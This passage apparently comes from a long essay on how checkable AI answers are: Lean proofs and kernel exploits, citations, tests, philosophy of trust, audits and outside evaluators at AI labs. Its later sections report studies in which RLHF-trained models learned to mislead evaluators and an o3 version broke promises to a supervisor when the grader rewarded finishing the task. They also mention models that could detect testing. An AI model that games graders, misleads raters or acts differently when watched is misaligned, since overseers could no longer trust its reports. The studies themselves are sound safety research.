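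Whether an answer can be checked also depends on who is checking it. Fok and Weld draw on older psychological research into group problem-solving, which found that a correct solution persuades the rest of the group only if those who couldn't find it know enough to recognise it. Far fewer people can follow an argument about liver enzymes than a line through a maze, which almost anyone can follow.

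### How a machine checks a proof

A computer can check an argument in place of a person if the argument is written in a sufficiently exact language. The most widely discussed such language is Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A user first writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof of it. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and rules. *Lean*, an MIT lecture by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a language model or a random process wrote the proof.

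Writing such proofs used to take so much work that the large projects needed teams of volunteers. AI has removed much of that work. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves.

One AI-written proof from October 2026 concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. Anyone can check a proposed choice by going down the list. Finding one by brute force can mean trying 2^n combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that there is some fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor,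 is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant, but the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has not verified the proof but that it is safe to assume the hypothesis is "toast". By then, OpenAI had published a Lean proof, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two computer scientists had posted simpler versions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also has a Lean version, and its web page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". People can therefore have excellent reasons to believe a theorem before anyone fully understands why it is true.

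### Whether the formal statement means what people think

The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows, but a person still has to read the statement to check that it says what was intended. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compared OpenAI's description of the Lean version of the refutation with the company's paper and found that the Lean version has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. This result is weaker but still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement itself and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

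Szeider also calculated that the paper's algorithm for achieving the stated bound is just an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Someone who took the proof to mean that computers can now solve such puzzles faster would be trusting a claim that nobody had proved.

Statements can also go wrong in much more ordinary ways. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on the formal statements in five widely used sets of Lean problems, including their various versions. The checks produced 4,833 warnings across roughly 10,000 statements. In 398 cases the computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, such as the rule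 that 2 − 3 equals 0 in its whole numbers, which start at zero.

That convention could hurt the patient. Suppose a program has to prove that her paracetamol stays within a daily limit of 4,000 mg, and its author writes this as "4,000 minus the amount taken is at least zero". In Lean's whole numbers, this statement is true however much she takes. If she takes 10,000 mg, the subtraction gives zero, so Lean accepts the proof.

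AI reviewers can miss such errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes the building of a Lean library for statistics. Three wrongly stated goals survived several rounds of review by the AI, and a human caught them by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The difference is smaller for the refutation, because its statement depends on definitions of a computing machine and of running time. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) shows how awkward these can be. Combining strings of bits and comparing the results is so obviously fast that he hadn't thought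 it worth mentioning in an ordinary proof, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

Checking a theorem also does not show that the prose accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A student who had submitted the wrong argument and saw the Lean proof pass might conclude that her argument was right.

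Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the closest one in the code. They don't claim that the written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Their point matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse the intermediate steps, but it also matters to anyone who wants her reasoning graded rather than her conclusion. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks students' written proofs by translating them into Lean. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the tool marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete.

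### Added assumptions and faulty checkers

A proof can also pass because someone has added an assumption. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference shows how an author who declares a false axiom can prove that 2 = 5. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Three are standard, and any others need justification.

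In September 2026 a security company used a flaw in Lean to produce a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough for a screenshot. When asked for a tiny piece of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled program returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The editor displayed the same blue check marks that it gives a real proof, so a reader could not have told the two apart from the check marks alone. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the real proof took about eleven days and uses only the three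 standard axioms.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof | The statement, the axioms and everything the proof imports |
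| List of axioms | No hidden gaps or added assumptions | The statement, and the honesty of the imported libraries' authors |
| Replaying the stored proof | Nothing slipped past the kernel during the build | The statement, and that no very cunning attacker wrote the code |
| Comparator, run with several kernels | The proof matches a separately written statement, and several checkers accept it | That statement, Comparator and its sandbox, Lean's logic, and that the checkers don't share a bug |

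Kernels do have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof had no gaps, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that Comparator was vulnerable too. One independent checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in that checker.

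None of this is a good reason to doubt the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also has a separate proof from Anthropic and simpler proofs by people. A fault like Kumar's lets through absurdities as easily as interesting theorems, so an accidental error is unlikely to trigger it. Such a fault is a reason to worry about a system that searches for anything the checker will accept. Even then, the reader only has to trust a few programs that many people examine and a statement she can read, and neither grows with the length of the proof.

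### What a citation lets a reader check

A link to a source is a much weaker certificate. The reader has to check whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the system left out sources that contradict it. Each check takes more work than the one before.

Checking that a cited source exists is quick. The lawyers who cited ChatGPT's invented cases in 2023 could have discovered the problem by looking for any one of them. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to read it, and real sources often don't fully support the claims they are cited for. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. With GPT-4o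 and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A working link is therefore poor evidence for the sentence next to it. These figures don't measure how often current systems mislead patients, since GPT-4o is now an old model and an unsupported statement can still be true.

Missing sources are the hardest part to check because reading the links will not reveal them. The patient's leaflet might support "yes" for most adults while a later safety notice warns people with kidney failure. She would have to search for the notice herself, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid. A system could reduce this work by showing what it searched for and the best evidence it found against its answer, though she would still have to trust that the search was fair.

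All this assumes that people open the links. Most people in the experiment with Theta did not, and links may get even less use outside a study. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and by the cost rule it is sensible not to check a trivial answer. But someone who never opens the links can't tell whether they support the answer, so if their presence makes her more confident, it raises only her felt trust.

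### What tests show about code

When an AI system writes a program, people usually check it by running it on inputs for which the right output is known. A failed test proves that either the program or the test is wrong, but passing proves only that the program gave the expected output on that input.

If a program passes 300 tests drawn at random from the cases it will handle in use, its failure rate is very likely below 1%, because a program that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But programmers rarely choose tests at random. A dose calculator might pass 300 tests on healthy adults and be wrong for every patient with kidney failure. If the same AI system wrote both the program and the tests, both may fail to account for kidney failure.

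A proof can cover every input at once, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. *Who watches the watchers* reports that an automatic tool fed many malformed files to a ZIP program, parts of which had proofs in Lean, and found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. The part that reads archives accepted whatever file size an archive declared, so a bad file could crash it, and no specification ruled this out. The other bug was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. A crafted 156-byte file could make it write far past the end of the memory it had reserved. Tests and proofs are therefore worth combining, since tests exercise the whole program, including the parts nobody specified.

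### Questions without a cheap check

Many of the questions people most want help with have no certificate. A forecast that a company will fail within a year can be tested only after the year is over, when the investor has already decided. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was accurate. Fok and Weld add that some outcomes depend partly on chance or on facts that neither the person nor the AI can see, so even perfect reasoning from the available facts would sometimes give the wrong answer.

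Medical questions often combine parts that are easy to check with parts that are hard to check. It is easy to check whether two boxes list the same ingredient, or whether two doses have been added correctly. A prediction that a tumour will respond to treatment is harder to check, and a second doctor's opinion may take as much work as the first. Dave, for example, has to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care. His doctor can look up the survival figures, but she can't use them to determine whether a few more years without enjoying food are worth having. Moral advice is even harder to check, because people may disagree about what would make it right.

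It is still worth making the checkable parts of such answers easy to check. If a system bases a prognosis on another patient's blood result, someone who reads the record can catch the error. But checking one part can make the whole answer look checked. A verified dose calculation beside "you can take both" would show that the total dose is under the limit, but the patient could easily read it as proof that the two medicines are safe together.

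## Whether checking replaces trust, and whose checks can support it

Suppose the patient gets into the habit of reading the leaflets every time the system answers a question about medicines. She is safer than before, but it seems odd to say that she trusts the system, since she is really acting on the leaflets. If she stops reading them and just takes the tablet, she trusts the system, but the leaflets no longer protect her. This suggests that checkable answers can't produce warranted trust at all:

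1. To trust a system is to depend on its answers without checking them.
2. The possibility of checking an answer gives a good reason to believe it only if someone does check it.
3. So a person who has this reason isn't trusting the system, and a person who is trusting the system doesn't have this reason.

Checking doesn't have to replace trust, because a person can base their trust on checks done by someone else, or on checks of other answers. But the claim that trust means not checking has serious defenders.

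### Trust as not checking

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They describe four doctors who use a medical AI system. The first has learned its error patterns over many uses and no longer supervises it. The second also thinks well of the system but is more careful, and keeps watching for errors that a skilled doctor should catch. The third is an enthusiast who has stopped watching because other doctors praised the system or because it is easy to use. The fourth is a newcomer who has no view of the system yet and checks everything. Only the first doctor has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi recommend, in which a justified belief that the system is trustworthy leads her to monitor it less.

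Trust in this full sense therefore requires more than not checking. A doctor who wants to test the system's output but isn't free to do so doesn't fully trust it. A patient who takes the tablet without checking it only because the pharmacy is closed doesn't fully trust it either.

Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations don't contribute to a user's trust, because a doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is right is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it. They consider the objection that someone who monitors a system and sees it do well may come to trust it more. They reply that this can't raise her trust in the earlier interactions, and that explanations support later trust only if they helped developers improve the system, which ordinary tests would show anyway. Their reply may be right about explanations, but it doesn't answer the objection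 when applied to checks. If a doctor checks a system for a month, finds it reliable and stops checking, she then trusts it without monitoring it, and the month of checks is her reason.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defines trust as a disposition to accept that something will do its job and to resist reopening the question. The definition covers objects such as ropes and the ground as well as people. A nervous beginner and an experienced climber depend equally on their ropes, but only the experienced climber has stopped wondering whether hers will hold, which leaves her free to think about the climb. Nguyen lost his trust in other drivers after one hit him head-on. He still relied on them just as much and thought no worse of the average driver, but he could no longer put the danger out of his mind.

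*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) draws on Nguyen to argue that organisations ask for incompatible attitudes when they want staff both to trust an AI system and to use its explanations. Explanations improve decisions only if someone examines them critically, and people who trust a system have stopped doing that. The conflict seems real for one person looking at one answer. For example, a clinician who trusts a prescribing tool may not read its explanations.

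Trust in Nguyen's sense rules out being generally ready to question each answer, but it still allows quite a lot of checking, including earlier tests and occasional spot checks. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times. A memory researcher can doubt human memory, including her own, and still trust her recollection of breakfast. Someone can question one of a friend's claims about a film without losing trust in the friend's knowledge of films.

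### What a sample can establish

If someone checks 30 of the system's answers, chosen at random, against a reliable reference and finds no errors, the system's error rate is very likely below 10%. The reasoning is the same as for the program that passed 300 random tests: with an error rate of 10%, the chance of finding no errors would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). In general, if the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

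| Answers checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 30 | 1 | about 15% |
| 150 | 0 | about 2% |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% |

Here, 95% confidence means that a system with an error rate above the limit would do this well less than 5% of the time.

The patient needs to be about 98% sure before she takes the tablet, so a sample of 150 answers to questions like hers, with no errors, would be roughly enough. If she trusts the system because of that sample, her trust is warranted even though she checks nothing tonight. If the system had been much worse, the sample would very probably have contained an error, and she would not have trusted it.

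A clean sample is a demanding test, though. A system that is wrong 1% of the time is good enough for her, but it would get through 150 checks without an error only about 22% of the time. With a larger sample, she can allow a few errors and reject fewer good systems.

The calculation assumes that the checker picks answers at random, rather than choosing ones that are easy to look up, and that the checks catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports a limit of 2% rather than 1%.

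Above all, later answers have to resemble the sampled ones. They may not if the developer updates the model, if a different group of patients starts using it, or if the system can detect when someone is testing it. The sampling therefore has to continue, which is hard for one person. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, and a user checks one answer in 20 at random. On average, she will go through about 200 answers before she catches an error, and she will miss about 19 others. At a few questions a month, that would take years. A pharmacy chain that handles 1,000 such answers a day and checks them at the same rate would check 50 and find about five errors on the first day.

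### Relying on other people's checks

*Attitudinal Tensions* suggests having some people trust and others deliberate. Ferrario and Loi develop a similar idea, in which the patient trusts a doctor and an AI system as a pair. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system that is on average more accurate than doctors with her level of experience. She checks which parts of the image influenced the system most, finds that they are far from the patient's skin lesion, and follows her own judgement. The patient benefits because the dermatologist did not fully trust the system. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

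A person and a system together can also perform quite differently from the system alone. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018) describes a trial of a program for diagnosing abdominal pain, with 40 junior doctors and more than 5,000 patients. The program was right only 64% of the time and very rarely corrected a doctor's wrong first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, hospital admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter attributes this to the forms and the computer, which encouraged the doctors to commit to a diagnosis. Testing the program alone would have missed this benefit, and that kind of test could just as easily miss a harm.

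Ferrario and Loi also think a patient with no data on how well her doctor uses AI can treat the system's explainability as a rough sign that the doctor and the AI are reliable together. This is too hopeful, given the experiments in which explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. Ferrario and Loi do call for research that directly measures the accuracy of doctor and AI together, which would be much better evidence.

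In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of relying on other people's checks. He argued that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reasons for a belief, then A has good reason to hold it too, even if A couldn't understand B's evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, call this kind of trust epistemic because it concerns people's beliefs and reasons rather than their actions.

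Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists often can know things only by trusting others, because no one has the time and skill to check everything. He was opposing an assumption much like the one behind the dilemma, that nobody can know something by trusting, since trust seems partly blind and knowledge seems to require evidence. Hardwig's answer seems clearly right, but it leaves the patient with the practical problem of finding a good reason to think that the expert has good reasons.

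Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- assessments by people who can judge expertise, such as the bodies that award qualifications
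- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these, and explained how a novice could judge one. A novice who can't assess the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still check on the day whether the eclipse happens.

He was more cautious about counting how many experts agree. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he tells them, they agree with him as often when he is wrong as when he is right. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Similarly, if two organisations test an AI system with the same flawed set of questions, the second clean result adds very little to the first.

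### Evidence that non-experts can use

The philosopher Onora O'Neill wants people to trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust those who aren't. She has long argued that institutions should not aim for more trust. In O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, she gives the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, whose victims would not have been better off trusting him more.

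An audit can help because it provides indirect evidence. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill calls this second-order information, meaning information about how well someone else performs a task. But she argues that many systems of accountability give the public nothing it can use. Doctors have patients sign consent forms the patients can't understand. School league tables are easy to read, but those that count good exam grades treat grades in different subjects as equivalent.

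Spiegelhalter summarises O'Neill's alternative as "intelligent openness", which requires information to be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable. Suppose a developer has measured how often its system is wrong about medicines. The figure is accessible if a patient can find it, and intelligible if it is in words she understands. To be useable, it has to help with her decision, so it should cover questions like hers and not just medical questions generally. It is assessable if someone can test whether it is true.

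The patient can rarely do that testing herself, but others can do it for her if the developer publishes enough detail. Spiegelhalter's example is Predict, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It offers five levels of explanation: a short verbal summary, graphs and numbers, text and tables on the methods, the mathematics, and the code. A patient can read the summary while a statistician reads the code. The code supports the patient's trust only if a statistician does read it and the patient would hear about any serious fault.

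Otherwise she has to use proxies, which are signs that tend to go with quality. O'Neill describes shoppers who know little about computers but can judge a brand name and a guarantee. She rejects popularity as a proxy, because 50,000 customers can all be wrong about a biscuit. A guarantee has a higher likelihood ratio than popularity because, like a promise to compensate patients for wrong answers, it costs the maker more if the product is bad. Customers who copy each other can make a bad product as popular as a good one.

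### Why trust the checkers?

If the patient trusts the system because a pharmacists' association has tested it, she needs a reason to trust the association. If her reason is that a regulator supervises the association, she needs a reason to trust the regulator, and so on.

One response is that reasons have to stop somewhere. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that the most basic trust, which people have toward their senses and surroundings as well as each other, comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. This is plausible for the patient's eyesight, which she can't check without using it or relying on someone else's. But it is a poor reason to trust an evaluator hired by an AI company without further checks, because people have ordinary grounds for doubting such an evaluator and ordinary ways to investigate it.

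Checking a checker can also be much easier than checking the original system, which makes the regress less serious. For example, a reader can repeat a few of the association's 300 tests without knowing how the model works. Several checkers can also examine the same system, so readers do not have to trust any one of them completely.

An evaluator's clean report is evidence, like any other signal. Suppose good systems always get a clean report, and the evaluator would find and publish a serious fault in a bad system 80% of the time. Bad systems then get a clean report 20% of the time, so good systems are five times as likely to get one. If restricted access lets the evaluator find the fault only 30% of the time, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4, however honest and skilled the evaluator is.

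Evaluators' right to publish can matter even more. Suppose a company hires four evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the company chooses which reports to release, it has a 59% chance of having at least one clean report to show. If all four evaluators publish, the chance that every report is clean is only 0.16%, though in practice it would be higher because evaluators use similar methods and tend to miss the same things.

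### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms were as follows.

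| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Access within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
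| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's terms on access are more generous than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but points out that its agreements with them fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

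Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Apollo seems to have used that right quickly. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo later reports that it found no subversion, readers will know that it might not have been able to find any.

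Redactions raise a similar problem, because a reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or bad news. Anthropic's terms partly solve this by letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR (2026) had already read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's stated reasons for its redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Readers still have to trust METR about the redactions, but METR has much less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

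The choice of evaluator is the weakest part of both arrangements. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in AI seeming safe. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

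*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

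Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its lack of authority matters less to someone who only wants to know what to believe, because if Anthropic threw METR out after a critical report, the public would notice and could draw its own conclusions. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are more worrying for that person, because they could soften a report without anyone noticing, even the people who wrote it. Evaluators with different funders and no ties to the company would be the best protection against that.

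Even an ideal evaluator supports trust only in what it has tested. METR and Apollo study whether AI systems might deceive their developers or escape their control, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. If all three reported no problems, the patient would have better reason to think that the system isn't working against her, but hardly any more reason to think that it is right about her two medicines. She would also need someone to have checked its answers about medicines.

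## Keeping the signals informative when systems are trained to win approval

A developer will probably keep training a system after someone has checked its answers about medicines, and that training can change how informative its explanations and confidence figures are. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings. Raters are often in a hurry and can't verify every answer, so they also reward tidy reasoning and a confident tone. Training then makes those features more common in all answers, including wrong ones.

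Suppose that before this training, a system gives a convincing explanation with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a convincing explanation raises the patient's odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 8:1. If training raises the two shares to 96% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.07, and the same explanation raises her odds only to about 4.3:1. The system may be exactly as accurate as before, and its users will probably like it more.

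### What happened when developers trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

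| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

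The outputs were hardly more accurate after training than before. In the first setting, the evaluators' verdicts became wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so they weren't being lazy.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The loss of contradictions matters because they are one of the few signs of error that people can use without knowing the subject. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

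The problem seems to have come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems mislead people.

*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 follow-up, found a similar pattern in models' language. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. Expressions of confidence face the same pressure. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one.

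Automatic graders don't remove the problem, because a model can learn to please them too. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

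The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Most of the late version's honesty in the 9% case therefore depended on what its documents said about the grader, which makes good behaviour under grading weaker evidence about such a model than it looks. These were unreleased versions of an old model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

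### Why some signals are harder to fake

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a signal can stay informative even when everyone wants to send it. Employers can't see how productive job applicants are, but they can infer it from education, even if that education teaches nothing useful, as long as it is harder for less productive people to get.

Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. An amount of education y costs an unproductive person y but a productive person only y/2, because she finds the courses easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises anyone's wage by 1, so it is worthwhile for a productive person if y* is below 2 and not worthwhile for an unproductive person if y* is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education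 cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

Applied to AI, the condition is that a signal must cost more to produce when the answer is bad, though it need not cost the honest party anything. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) points out that the potential cost of cheating is what keeps signals honest. That cost can also come after the signal. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the example of animals, from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys, that ignore or shun individuals who often send unreliable signals.

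*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that take no effort to send and bind nobody, can still be informative if the two sides' interests are similar enough. Scoring rules for confidence align interests in this way by making exaggeration disadvantageous, even though "95% sure" is as easy to write as "50% sure", whereas rewards for approval make exaggeration advantageous again.

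The signals on the patient's screen meet the condition to very different degrees.

| Signal | Cost of producing it for a wrong answer | What would raise the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Little more than for a right answer, if the reader can't check the steps | A checker who can find the bad step |
| Stated confidence | No more than for a right answer | Comparing the figures with the outcomes |
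| Citations | Low for a link to a relevant page, higher for a reliable page that supports the false claim | Someone who opens the page and reads it |
| Formal proof | Very high, because a false statement has no valid proof | Reviewing the statement and axioms, and fixing flaws in the checker |

Proofs meet the condition best, but only for the statement that the computer checked. Reasoning can rank higher in the table when somebody checks part of it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes this kind of middle course between cheap talk and costly signals, with AI agents giving structured reasons and doing limited checks on one another's.

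### How much auditing is enough

Suppose a system doesn't know the answer to a question. If it admits this, it earns 0. If it bluffs, by giving a confident answer with an invented justification, it earns 1 when nobody checks and −9 when an auditor catches it. If auditors check a share a of all answers and catch every bluff, a bluff earns on average

(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a

This is above zero only if a is below 10%, so bluffing is no longer worthwhile once auditors check more than 10% of answers. With a penalty of 99, checking just over 1% would be enough.

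A bluff can also be right. If a guess has a probability p of being right and auditors penalise only wrong answers, its average score is 1 − 10a(1 − p), where a is the share of answers audited. At an audit rate of 20%, guessing is worthwhile whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If auditors check everything, it is worthwhile only above 90%, the same threshold as on a test that deducts nine points for each wrong answer. The patient wants an answer only if the system is at least 98% sure. To set that threshold while checking one answer in ten, the auditors would need a penalty of 499.

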